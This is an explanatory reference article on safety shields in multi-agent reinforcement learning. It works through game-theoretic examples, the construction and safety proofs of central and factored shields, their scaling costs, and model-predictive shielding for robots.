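# Shields in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what they guarantee about safety and what they leave open about equilibrium

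## Agents, unsafe actions and equilibria: the background

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is any program that chooses actions and receives rewards, such as the controller of a warehouse robot or a simulated car. Learning this way can cause collisions. To prevent them, a shield sits between the agents and their environment and restricts or corrects actions at run time, both during and after training, so that a safety specification holds. A safety specification is a formal statement that something bad never happens.

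Shields come from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves how systems behave. Game theory studies what several learners with their own interests end up doing, and a proof in one field does not answer the other's questions. Even if a shield provably keeps two cars from colliding, either car might still do better by driving differently, and their training might never converge.

### From one learner to several

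In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. Over many episodes it adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, to increase its return. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The usual model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. An agent cannot know which action is best until it has tried the alternatives, so learning algorithms mix exploitation, taking the action that has worked best so far, with exploration, trying others, often at random.

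A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends this model to several agents. It has a finite set of agents, a finite set of states S, a set of actions Aⁱ for each agent i, a transition function P, a reward function Rⁱ for each agent and a discount factor γ. In each state all the agents act at once, and their actions form the joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ). The game then moves from state s to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and agent i receives Rⁱ(s, a, s′). A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state and a single round is the payoff table from introductory game theory.

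The type of game depends on the agents' rewards. In a cooperative game, all agents pursue a common return, as a team of rescue drones might. In a two-player zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. Most traffic is a mix of the two, because drivers share an interest in avoiding a crash but each would rather the other waited.

Safety is also a property of the joint action. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a blue and an orange agent in adjacent cells of a six-cell corridor, with blue on the left. Each can move left, move right or stay, and three of the nine joint actions end in a collision. If orange moves left, it hits blue when blue stays or moves right, but not when blue moves left at the same time. Orange's move left therefore can't be classified as safe or unsafe without knowing what blue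 does.

### Why a penalty does not prevent collisions

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever agents collide can discourage collisions, but a learner discovers the penalty only after a collision. It also keeps exploring afterwards, so it may collide again.

To test how well larger penalties prevent collisions, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues placed pairs of agents in four grid mazes, varied the penalty and counted collisions after 1,000 training episodes. Under independent Q-learning, where each agent estimates the value of its own actions and uses no information about the other, raising the penalty did not guarantee collision-free runs, and it made the agents slower to reach their targets. In two of the mazes, they learned to avoid the penalty by giving up on the target altogether. CQ-learning, an algorithm in which an agent takes the other into account only where it detects conflicts,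 did better. Collisions fell quickly with a fairly small penalty, though not to zero. The test runs kept a 5% exploration rate, so some of the remaining collisions may come from random moves rather than bad policies, though the distinction makes little practical difference for a physical robot.

Even with a single agent, a good reward is poor evidence of safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart for each crash into a wall. Without a shield, the car's reward rose over training, but it was still crashing at the end. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent that had to cross a grid without slipping into lava reached a reasonable reward but kept committing safety violations throughout training.

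Even an agent that has stopped exploring and only exploits what it knows is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024). The paper groups the remedies into three kinds: reshaping the reward, adding a second cost function as a constraint, and blocking unsafe actions at run time, which is what shields do.

### Shields before and after the choice

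A shield needs a definition of which actions are unsafe. Researchers usually write this definition, called the specification, in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". A typical specification is "always, the two agents are not in the same cell".

An action counts as unsafe if it could lead to a violation that the agent can no longer prevent, even if the violation isn't immediate. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. Its inflow valve admits up to two litres a second and, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

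A pre-posed shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, removes the unsafe actions at every step before the agent chooses from those that remain. This amounts to an action mask, and Koenighofer and colleagues note that several standard algorithms have versions that accept one. A pre-posed shield can be awkward to add to an algorithm that has no such version.

A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely, then passes a safe choice through unchanged or replaces an unsafe one with a safe action. This works even with a finished policy that was not designed for a shield. Pre-posed and post-posed shields share much of their computation. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), the post-posed shield takes one action from the set that a pre-posed shield would return, preferably the agent's own choice if it is in the set.

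When a shield replaces an agent's action, the learner needs a rule for assigning reward. Suppose a car chooses to go and the shield makes it yield. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two rules. The learner can record a punishment for going, which discourages that action without a crash, or it can credit going with the reward that yielding earned. Under the second rule, the agent has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions, because the shield replaces them with safe ones without penalty. Punishment gives it a reason to stop but doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training under either rule. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action the shield executed, because a careless integration makes it unclear which action earned which reward.

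These choices affect what an agent learns. In one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, the only agent to find the optimal path ranked three actions for the shield to choose from and received no penalty for corrections. With several agents, the choices affect more than the quality of a path, because a penalty or a replacement changes the payoffs from which every agent learns. The agents end up playing a shielded game, meaning the original game with the shield's restrictions, replacements and penalties in force. Its incentives may differ from those of the game the designer wrote down.

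Koenighofer and colleagues distinguish between absolute and probabilistic safety guarantees for shields. An absolute guarantee holds whatever the environment does within the assumed model. Under a probabilistic guarantee, the shield permits an action as long as the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps can still be kept below a threshold. The lava experiment used probabilistic shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, which allowed a small number of violations. From here on, "safe" refers to the absolute guarantee unless a threshold is mentioned.

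### The crossing game and its equilibria

The running example, written for this reference, is a variant of the game Chicken. Two cars reach a crossing at the same moment and each chooses to go or to yield. The first number in each cell is car 1's payoff and the second is car 2's.

| | Car 2 yields | Car 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Car 1 goes** | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

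The safety specification forbids only (go, go). *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a two-agent example with the same pattern of safe and unsafe joint actions, but its agents share one team reward. Here each car has its own reward, so the two cars can prefer different joint actions.

A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most it can get while the others' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which everyone plays a best response, so that no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Writing Uᵢ(π) for agent i's expected return under the joint policy π, and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone else, the condition is

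Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

In the crossing game, (go, yield) passes this test. The car that goes gets 5 and would get 3 by yielding, while the car that yields gets 1 and would get −10 by going. By symmetry, (yield, go) also passes. These are the two pure equilibria, in which neither car randomises. The outcome (yield, yield) fails because either car could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by going.

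There is also a mixed equilibrium. Suppose car 2 goes with probability q. Car 1 then expects

- 5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q from going, and
- 3(1 − q) + 1q = 3 − 2q from yielding.

The two expected payoffs are equal when 13q = 2, that is, when q = 2/13. If both cars go with probability 2/13, each expects 35/13, or about 2.7, from either action, so neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. This is an equilibrium, but the cars crash with probability (2/13)² = 4/169, or about 2.4% of the time, so an equilibrium need not be safe.

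A heavier penalty lowers the crash rate here, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. If the crash penalty for each car is C instead of 10, the same calculation gives q = 2/(C + 3). The cars then crash in about 0.04% of crossings at C = 100 and about 0.0004% at C = 1,000. Exploration makes crashes more frequent. Suppose the cars settle on the safe equilibrium (go, yield), but each picks an action uniformly at random one time in ten. The yielding car then goes 5% of the time and the other 95%, so they crash in about 4.8% of crossings, whatever the penalty.

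Few learning algorithms land exactly on an equilibrium, so it helps to have a measure of the distance. The best-response gap is the most that any one agent could gain by changing its policy alone:

gap(π) = maxᵢ max over πᵢ′ of [Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π)].

The gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In the crossing game it is 2 at (yield, yield) and 11 at (go, go). Computing it means fixing every agent's policy but one, finding the best policy for the remaining agent, and repeating this for each agent. This is easy in a two-by-two table, but in a large game finding a best response is itself a reinforcement learning problem, and a search that misses the best deviation understates the gap. A small gap bounds what any agent could gain by deviating, but the policies and their payoffs may still be far from those of any exact equilibrium.

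### Three things called convergence

The word "convergence" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature, because it covers at least three different observations.

Learning converges in the strict sense when the learners' policies approach a fixed limit as training goes on. That limit need not be an equilibrium. Two cars whose learning rates shrink too quickly could settle at (yield, yield), where either could still gain 2 by changing its action alone.

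A weaker sense concerns average play. The frequencies of the joint actions, counted over the whole of training, approach a limit, while the policies may keep changing. Suppose each car always plays the best response to what the other did the day before. If they start from (yield, yield), both go the next day, both yield the day after, and they keep alternating. The frequencies of (yield, yield) and (go, go) each approach one half, but the policies never settle. The cars average −3.5 each, although a car that yielded every day would get 1 a day from the second day on, because the other would respond by going. Theorems connect average play to an equilibrium for some games and some learning rules, but this example shows that the connection does not hold in general.

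The flattening of the reward curve, a plot of reward per episode against training time, is weaker still. The curve is easy to produce, and most experimental papers rely on it. The alternating cars would produce a flat curve if the plot averaged rewards over a few days. Even without cycling, a plot of total reward cannot distinguish an equilibrium from an outcome that either car would want to leave, because the two payoffs add up to 6 at both (yield, yield) and (go, yield). ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use curves of accumulated reward as evidence that their shielded learners converge, and say that a full theoretical analysis of convergence was out of scope.

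The theory is much more complete for a single learner. Alshiekh and colleagues observe that a shield and a Markov decision process together form another Markov decision process, whose state combines the environment's state with the shield's internal state. Any algorithm that provably converges on Markov decision processes therefore also converges with the shield in place, provided the learner can observe the shield's state where it matters and the shield's rule for replacing actions does not change over time.

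The argument fails when a second agent is also learning. If each agent treats the others as part of its environment, that environment changes whenever they update their policies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that an independent learner faces a Markov decision process when the other agents are stationary, but not when they are learning. A shield limits the actions the other agents can take at each step but does not stop them learning.

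### Safety, incentives and learning

Safety proofs, equilibria and convergence results concern different things. A safety proof concerns the executions that a joint policy can generate. In the definition that Adalat and colleagues use, a joint policy satisfies a specification only if every such execution does, so any positive probability of a crash is a failure. This definition does not involve rewards. An equilibrium concerns incentives, and compares what each agent gets with what it could get by acting differently. Convergence concerns the sequence of policies that a learning rule produces, so it depends on the rule as well as the game.

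The crossing game includes most combinations of safety, equilibrium and convergence. The outcome (yield, yield) is safe but not an equilibrium, the mixed equilibrium is unsafe, and (go, yield) is both safe and an equilibrium. If two cars alternated forever between (go, yield) and (yield, go), they would be safe at every step of training, but training would never converge. For a given shield, we want to know whether the safe behaviour it enforces is also an equilibrium and whether learning converges to it. Both answers depend partly on how the shield is built and on which equilibria remain in the shielded game.

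### Where shields come from

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed shields in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for hardware designs too complex to verify in full. A shield is a small extra component that monitors a circuit's inputs and outputs. It changes an output only when that output would violate one of a few critical properties, and it changes it as little as possible. Their worked example is a traffic-light controller that must never show green to a highway and a farm road at once. The crossing game has the same safety rule but adds drivers. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to single-agent reinforcement learning in 2017, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended them to several agents in 2021. Adalat and colleagues date multi-agent shielding from the 2021 paper, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe as the first safety-constrained method for multi-agent reinforcement learning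 that they know of. That description is slightly too broad, because *MAMPS* (2019) had already presented an algorithm that provably keeps an arbitrary learned multi-agent policy safe by computing the shielding at run time instead of in advance. The 2021 paper's narrower claim, to be the first to guarantee specifications written in temporal logic for several learning agents, is better supported.

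## How one shield for all agents is built, and why it is safe

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended shields from one learner to several by treating all the agents as one player whose move is the joint action. Their central shield is post-posed, meaning it checks each joint action after the agents have chosen it. Most of the computation happens before training, when a synthesis tool builds the shield from a model of the environment and a safety specification.

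### Two automata and a game

The construction uses two finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states that read a sequence of symbols and change state with each one. Both automata read the same symbols. Each symbol pairs a joint action with a coarse observation of the environment, l = f(s), where s is the full state. In the six-cell corridor with a blue and an orange agent, the observation is d, blue's position minus orange's, so d = −1 when blue is directly to the left of orange.

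The first automaton is the environment abstraction, which describes how observations can follow one another. For example, from d = −1, the joint action (stay, left) leads to d = 0 (Blue's action comes first in each pair). The abstraction leaves out rewards, targets and anything else that does not affect safety. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough to build one for a team of search-and-rescue robots. The images would be too coarse for planning routes, so the robots would still have to learn about the terrain.

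The second automaton is the safety specification, which a standard algorithm translates from a temporal logic formula. In the corridor, it forbids d = 0, the three colliding joint actions at d = −1, and their mirror images at d = 1. The formula has to list (right, left) explicitly because two agents that swap cells go from d = −1 to d = 1 without sharing a cell. When a run breaks the specification, the automaton enters a rejecting state and never leaves it.

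The tool then combines the two automata into a safety game with two players. A game state g = (qᵉ, qˢ) holds the current state of each automaton. In each round the environment player picks an observation l, the agents' player answers with a joint action a, and the game moves to

δ(g, l, a) = (δᵉ(qᵉ, (l, a)), δˢ(qˢ, (l, a))).

The player representing the agents wins if the specification automaton never reaches a rejecting state. The environment player represents everything the agents cannot control, such as wind or a slippery floor. Because the game treats this player as an opponent, the shield has to work in the worst case.

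This opponent needs limits, or it could cause a collision at will. In Alshiekh and colleagues' definition, the agents win a play as soon as the environment does something the abstraction rules out. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' definition lacks this clause. Read literally, it lets the environment player set d = 0 at any moment, so the agents could not win from any state. Their corridor example makes sense only if some such limit applies, so they presumably intended one.

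### The winning region

The winning region W is the set of game states from which the agents' player can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment player does. To find W, the tool starts with every state that does not already violate the specification. It then removes each state where the environment player can choose an observation for which every joint action leads out of the set. Removing those states may make others fail the same test, so the tool repeats the step until nothing changes. The process must stop because the number of states is finite, and the states that remain are W.

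Adalat and colleagues call this set a greatest fixed point and compute it with the same kind of shrinking sequence. Koenighofer and colleagues describe the computation in terms of the dangerous states, a set they grow backwards from the unsafe ones. They note that the computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph.

In the corridor, the first round removes nothing, because two agents in different cells can always stay where they are. The elimination matters when agents have momentum and must start braking well before they would crash, just as the water-tank shield must act before the tank is full. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) tests shields on two particles moving on a grid, where each particle's action is added to its previous movement.

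As a simpler example of the elimination, suppose two robots drive towards each other along a corridor, each at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At every step, each robot keeps its speed or changes it by one, then moves at the new speed. The gap is the difference between their positions, so adjacent robots have a gap of 1, and a gap of 0 or less is a crash. The table gives the smallest gap that survives each round of elimination when both robots have the same speed.

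| Speed of each robot | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose both robots are at speed 3 with a gap of 6. If both brake, they move two cells each and the gap falls to 2. If both brake again, they move one cell each and crash. A filter that checks only one step ahead would accept the starting state, since braking avoids a crash on the next step, but the second round of elimination removes it. From a gap of 7, braking leaves gaps of 3 and then 1, and the robots stop in time.

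### Changing as few actions as possible

If the chosen joint action a keeps the game inside W, the shield outputs a. Otherwise, it outputs a joint action that keeps the game inside W and changes as few agents' actions as possible. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues call this minimal interference. They took the idea from the single-agent case, where it meant only that a shield should step in as rarely as possible, and added the condition on how many agents are affected. The shield also gives a constant penalty to each agent whose action it changed.

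In their corridor example, the agents choose (stay, left), which would send orange into blue. The shield substitutes (stay, stay) and gives orange the penalty d = −1. The rule alone does not determine this correction, because changing one action could also give (stay, right) or (left, left), and both avoid the collision. Under (left, left), blue would receive the penalty even though it had chosen to stay. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do not say how the shield should choose among equally small corrections.

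The rule has a stranger result when the agents choose (right, left) and head straight for each other. Stopping only one does not help, because the other still runs into it, and stopping both changes two actions. The only corrections that change one action are (left, left) and (right, right), so the shield must make one agent retreat while the other follows. This disadvantages only the retreating agent. Counting changed actions is a reasonable measure of interference, but here it rules out stopping both agents, which most people would consider gentler.

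Similar ties arise with momentum. Suppose both robots have speed 2 and the gap between them is 10. If both accelerate to speed 3, the gap falls to 4, and that state is outside W. If only one accelerates, the gap falls to 5, and full braking from there leaves gaps of 2 and then 1. So either robot may accelerate, but not both, just as either car in the crossing game may go if the other yields. When both robots try to accelerate, the shield has to block one of them.

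Alshiekh and colleagues prove a stronger form of minimal interference for a single agent. For any action the shield blocks, they construct an environment consistent with the abstraction in which allowing that action would create a positive probability of a violation, whatever the agent did later. The shield therefore blocks only what it must, given the information in the abstraction. The argument also works for joint actions, because the central construction treats the agents as one player. In the crossing game, a central shield blocks only (go, go) and permits the other three joint actions.

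### The safety proof

Let g₀, g₁, g₂, … be the game states that a central shield passes through as the agents act. To prove that the shield works, we show by induction over time that every one of these states lies in W.

The initial state g₀ lies in W by assumption. Suppose that gₜ lies in W and the environment produces the observation lₜ. By the definition of W, at least one joint action then leads to a state in W. The shield passes on the agents' joint action if that action leads to a state in W and otherwise substitutes one that does, so gₜ₊₁ also lies in W. No state in W violates the specification, so the specification holds at every step.

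The argument uses the game, the start state and the shield's output rule, but not rewards, discount factors, policies or learning algorithms. It therefore holds for agents that choose at random, for fully trained agents, and even for agents that are trying to crash. It depends on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. The argument is general enough so that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could attach the same kind of shield to different learning algorithms without a new proof.

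It also means that the proof establishes nothing about equilibria. If we swap the payoffs 5 and 3 in the crossing game, a car facing one that yields gets 5 by yielding and 3 by going. Then (yield, yield) becomes an equilibrium, while (go, yield) and (yield, go) stop being equilibria. The shield still permits the same three joint actions, and its safety proof stays the same.

### What the proof takes for granted

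The proof assumes that the abstraction covers everything the real environment can do, that the start state lies in the winning region, and that every agent carries out the action the shield outputs.

Alshiekh and colleagues require the abstraction, an automaton, to accept every sequence of observations and actions that the real environment can produce. It may also allow events that never happen, but the shield then blocks more than it needs to. Leaving out an event that does happen can break the guarantee.

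This mistake is easy to make, even in the corridor. Suppose blue is in cell 1, against the wall, and orange is in cell 2. If both try to move left, the wall stops blue, and orange runs into blue. An abstraction that tracks only the distance and assumes that every move succeeds would classify (left, left) as safe. One remedy is for the abstraction to allow that any move may fail. The shield is then safe near walls, but whenever blue is directly left of orange, it permits only four of the nine joint actions instead of six. Tracking the agents' exact positions would avoid this loss but would make the game larger.

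Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their abstractions, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before getting accurate ones. Their environments were small grids whose rules they had written themselves. For a physical system, nobody can check the abstraction against a complete set of rules. Koenighofer and colleagues add that a shield cannot compensate for a vision system that misclassifies an object, because the shield receives the same wrong observation.

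*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* addresses part of this problem with TempestPy, a library that connects shield synthesis to standard training code. For a family of grid environments, the accompanying tools generate the formal model directly from the environment's definition, so the model matches the environment by construction. For other environments, users have to write the model themselves, along with a function that translates the learner's observations into the model's states.

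If the start state lies outside W, no shield exists. Two robots that begin at speed 3 with a gap of 6 will crash whatever they do, and a designer can only change the starting conditions or, as Koenighofer and colleagues suggest, lower the safety requirement. The system can also leave W later, if the real environment does something that the abstraction excluded. A practical shield then needs a fallback, such as braking or taking the least risky action, which may well help even though the safety proof no longer applies.

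The third premise, that every agent obeys, is the most demanding with several agents. The shield must receive every agent's choice before any agent acts, and each agent must execute any replacement. Melcer and colleagues object that this assumes instantaneous communication with a central coordinator, which is unavailable in many environments. If a message arrives late or a brake fails, the executed joint action may differ from the one the shield approved.

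### Agents that the shield does not control

A shield can still protect some agents from others that it does not control, such as human drivers. The designer moves the uncontrolled agents to the environment's side of the game and assumes that they will do the worst thing possible. If the shield controls only car 1 in the crossing game, it can guarantee safety only by making car 1 always yield, because car 2 might go.

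Koenighofer and colleagues use this approach for a delivery drone that shares its airspace with a second drone, which they model as trying to collide with it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach to games with chance events and any number of players. The designer names a coalition of agents for the shield to guard, and the tool computes the risk of each action as if all other players were working against the coalition. In the demonstration, a learner had to cross a grid that an adversary patrolled. With a risk threshold of zero, the shielded learner reliably avoided the adversary.

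In TempestPy's games only one player moves in each state, but in a Markov game the agents move at the same time. To cover simultaneous moves safely, the designer has to let the uncontrolled agents move last, as if they had seen the protected agents' choices. If they moved first, the shield could rely on information that no agent has when it acts. The toolkit also lists every state of the model, which restricts it to small state spaces, and an interface to a popular library of multi-agent environments is planned but not yet available.

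Koenighofer and colleagues show that when the threshold is above zero, a shield that evaluates each action separately can let risks add up. It permits a risky action because the agent could be careful afterwards, then permits another at the next step for the same reason. TempestPy evaluates actions this way. Its developers describe the shields as provably enforcing the chosen threshold, which is correct at zero but too strong a claim for higher thresholds.

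### How the cost grows

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to its size, but the numbers of joint states and joint actions both grow exponentially with the number of agents.

On a ten-by-ten grid, two agents can have 361 relative positions, three can have 73,441, and four about 11.8 million. With five actions per agent, there are 25, 125 and 625 joint actions respectively. The game therefore has about 9,000 combinations of relative position and joint action for two agents, 9.2 million for three and 7.4 billion for four, before the designer adds speeds or any history that the specification depends on.

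The published results fit this pattern. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues computed all the shields they used within two minutes on an ordinary computer, but on their grid maps they could not synthesise a central shield for more than two agents. Melcer and colleagues needed about five minutes on a laptop for two agents on similar maps. Their synthesis tool produced a shield with 71,130 states for the grid and one with 170,348 for the particles with momentum. Many of the grid shield's states were duplicates or could not be reached in any run, and the researchers removed them, but the tool had to build the larger version first.

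A finer model makes a central shield slower to compute, even with two agents. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, modelled a line of three cars, with the environment driving the first and agents driving the other two. Each agent had to stay less than 200 metres behind the car in front without hitting it. They stopped the synthesis of a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, synthesis took 78 minutes. Computing separate shields for the same reduced problem took 3 seconds.

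All these figures are for a shield that can observe everything relevant to safety. If it cannot, it has to track the set of states the system might be in, and the number of possible sets also grows exponentially. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes central synthesis as intractable for large partially observable models.

### Learning the model from samples

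The construction so far assumes a correct model of the environment, but reinforcement learning is usually used when no such model is available. Several single-agent papers from 2026 relax this assumption. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough theory.

Their method starts with repeated trials of each action in each state, usually in a simulator. For every transition probability, the trials yield an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield must keep the risk of a violation below a limit p even under the worst probabilities within these intervals. To stop risks from adding up over successive steps, the shield tracks a risk budget that starts at p. At each step, it permits only those randomised choices whose worst-case expected budget at the next step is no higher than the current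 budget.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits keeps the probability of a violation in the real environment to at most p. In their experiments, the intervals were correct with 95% confidence.

This is weaker than an absolute guarantee, and more samples cannot make it absolute. If N trials never produce a particular transition, the upper end of its interval is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N), where τ is the accepted chance that the interval is wrong. With τ = 0.05, this is about 31% after 10 trials and 0.018% after 20,000, but it never reaches zero. Building an absolute shield requires knowing that some transitions are impossible, which sampling alone cannot establish. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the set of possible transitions is known or that every possible transition has at least a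 known minimum probability.

The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action pair. The robust shields met the safety limit. Shields that used the most likely value of each probability instead of an interval often missed the limit at small and moderate sample sizes, though they often earned good rewards. With few samples, however, the robust method's intervals in one Pacman version were so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit.

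Two other methods keep learning the model during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield and the policy together, but assumes the possible transitions are known and the environment does not change. *RECREG* (2026) either estimates the transition probabilities or directly learns a function that predicts the risk of each action. Its version for large neural networks offers safety guarantees only if the learned model is well calibrated.

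How much of this carries over to several learners depends on whether the shield controls all of them. If it does, the robust method should still work in principle. The chance of each next state, given the current state and the joint action, does not depend on how the agents learn, so samples from early in training stay valid. The obstacle is the number of samples, which at 20,000 per combination would be about 180 million for two agents on the ten-by-ten grid and about 184 billion for three. The shield would also have to restrict the probabilities of joint actions. Agents that randomise independently cannot fully coordinate these, so a central device might have to draw the actions for them.

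If another learner remains outside the shield, the samples also reflect its behaviour. Samples from early in training reflect a policy that the learner no longer follows, so the intervals can miss the true probabilities no matter how many samples are used. The designer can still assume worst-case behaviour from that learner, as in the adversarial approach, and estimate only the physical uncertainty from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave extending robust shielding to stochastic games for future work.

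## Proofs of safety when the shield is divided among agents

A central shield takes too much computation for more than a few agents, and it requires every agent to report its choice and wait for a reply before anyone moves. Researchers have tried to avoid one or both problems by dividing the shield between regions of the map, short stretches of time, or agents. Each method has an argument that the agents stay safe, although one of these arguments has a gap. Most of the methods also block some safe joint actions.

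### What separate menus cannot keep

In the crossing game, a central shield permits (yield, yield), (go, yield) and (yield, go). Suppose instead that each car has its own set of permitted actions and chooses from it without knowing the other's choice. Every combination of choices must then be safe, which is the defining property of a Cartesian shield. (The name comes from the Cartesian product, the set of all combinations.) If both sets include going, the cars can crash, so at most one set can include it. A Cartesian shield therefore cannot permit both (go, yield) and (yield, go) in the same state.

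The most cautious menus allow an action only if it is safe whatever the other car does. Going fails this test for both cars, so only (yield, yield) is left. But if car 2 commits to yielding, car 1's menu can safely include both actions. This restores (go, yield) but rules out (yield, go).

The loss grows with the number of cars. If n cars reach a crossing that only one can use at a time, n + 1 joint actions are safe. Two of these joint actions remain when all cars but one commit to yielding, and only one remains under cautious menus.

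How much this matters depends on the rewards. The payoffs in the crossing game add up to 6 in all three safe outcomes, so if both cars always yielded, the team's total would not suffer, but each car would lose the chance to earn 5. In the version that Adalat and colleagues use, the team does best when one particular agent takes the risky action, which cautious menus exclude.

Menus can differ from state to state, so a Cartesian shield could let the cars take turns if the state recorded whose turn it was. Someone would still have to decide the order before the cars arrived.

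### One shield for each region

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues built a factored shield, a set of smaller shields that are each computed in advance for one region of the map and applied to whichever agents are inside it. They chose the regions by hand, and on their grid maps every region was a block of three by three cells.

Inside a region, the shield works like a central shield for the agents there. Moves between regions are harder to handle. Suppose one shield covers cells 1 to 3 of the six-cell corridor and another covers cells 4 to 6, with blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4. If orange tries to move left, the algorithm turns the move into two requests, one to leave the right-hand shield and one to join the left-hand shield. Orange moves only if both shields accept. If blue is staying in cell 3, the left-hand shield rejects the request to join, and orange takes a default safe action, which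 here is to stay in cell 4.

The safety proof goes through the possible cases. If no agent is crossing a border, each shield outputs a safe joint action for its own region, and agents in different regions can't collide. If an agent does cross, both shields have approved the move. If either shield rejects the move, the agent stays where it is, so every shield must treat a request to leave as one that might fail. This also stops blue and orange from swapping cells across the border. Blue's request to leave cell 3 might fail, so the left-hand shield doesn't let orange in.

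The precaution slows the agents down. Suppose a third agent, green, follows orange from cell 5. If orange gets into cell 3, green could safely move into cell 4 at the same time, and a central shield would permit it. The right-hand shield makes green wait, because orange might still be in cell 4. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this delay coordination overhead and designed their own shields to avoid it. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also give it as one reason factored shields sometimes lead to worse policies than central ones.

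The proof also requires a default action that is safe at every border. An agent on a grid can always stay put, but a robot moving at three cells per step cannot stop immediately. It would have to ask permission before it was too close to stop, and the designer would have to build the braking distance into the regions.

The size of each smaller shield depends on how many agents it can hold at once, not on the total number. This let ElSayed-Aly and colleagues shield four agents in a navigation task where a central shield was infeasible. Brorholt and colleagues object that the method saves much only if few agents ever interact. If all the agents might gather in one region, its shield has to cover as many joint actions as a central shield would. Agents and shields must still communicate at every step.

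### Looking ahead with a backup plan

Another way to save computation is to check, at each step, only the states that the agents are about to reach. *MAMPS*, by Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, describes such an algorithm, called multi-agent model predictive shielding. It overrides the learned policies when they would lead to a state from which the agents could not recover.

The designer must supply a set of stable states, in which the agents can remain safe forever, and a recovery policy for reaching one. In the paper's example, the agents are robots on a plane. A state is stable if all the robots are at rest and none is touching anything, and the recovery policy is to brake as hard as possible. The backup policy is to brake to a halt and then stay there. A state is recoverable if the backup policy would bring every robot to rest without a collision within a fixed number of steps.

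At each step, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Assume that every robot follows its learned policy, and simulate one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for all robots. If they all come to rest safely, carry out the step.
3. Otherwise, switch the robots that failed the test to the backup policy for this step, and test again.
4. If the test still fails but there are no further robots to switch, switch all of them.

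The repetition is necessary because braking can endanger others. In one of the paper's illustrations, the middle of three robots brakes to avoid an obstacle, and the robot on its right would then run into the middle one. The algorithm makes both brake, while the robot on the left carries on. A simpler version that treats the group as one robot would stop all three.

Finding the smallest set of robots to switch could require testing every combination, of which there are 1,024 for ten robots. The algorithm tests at most eleven, because each failed test switches at least one more robot, but it can switch more robots than necessary. In the crossing game, if both cars choose to go, both fail the test and switch to yielding, although switching one would have been enough.

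According to the theorem, robots that start in a stable state stay safe forever. Every stable state is recoverable, so the proof only has to show that the algorithm always moves the robots from one recoverable state to another. If the algorithm finds a mix of learned and backup policies that passes the test, the next state is recoverable by definition. Otherwise, it puts every robot on the backup policy. That policy would already have brought the robots safely to rest from their current state, and it still will after they follow it for one step, so the next state is recoverable too.

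The short simulation proves safety for all time because it must end with the robots at rest. In the experiments, it ran for at most 120 steps of 0.025 seconds, or 3 seconds in total, which is how long a robot at top speed needed to stop.

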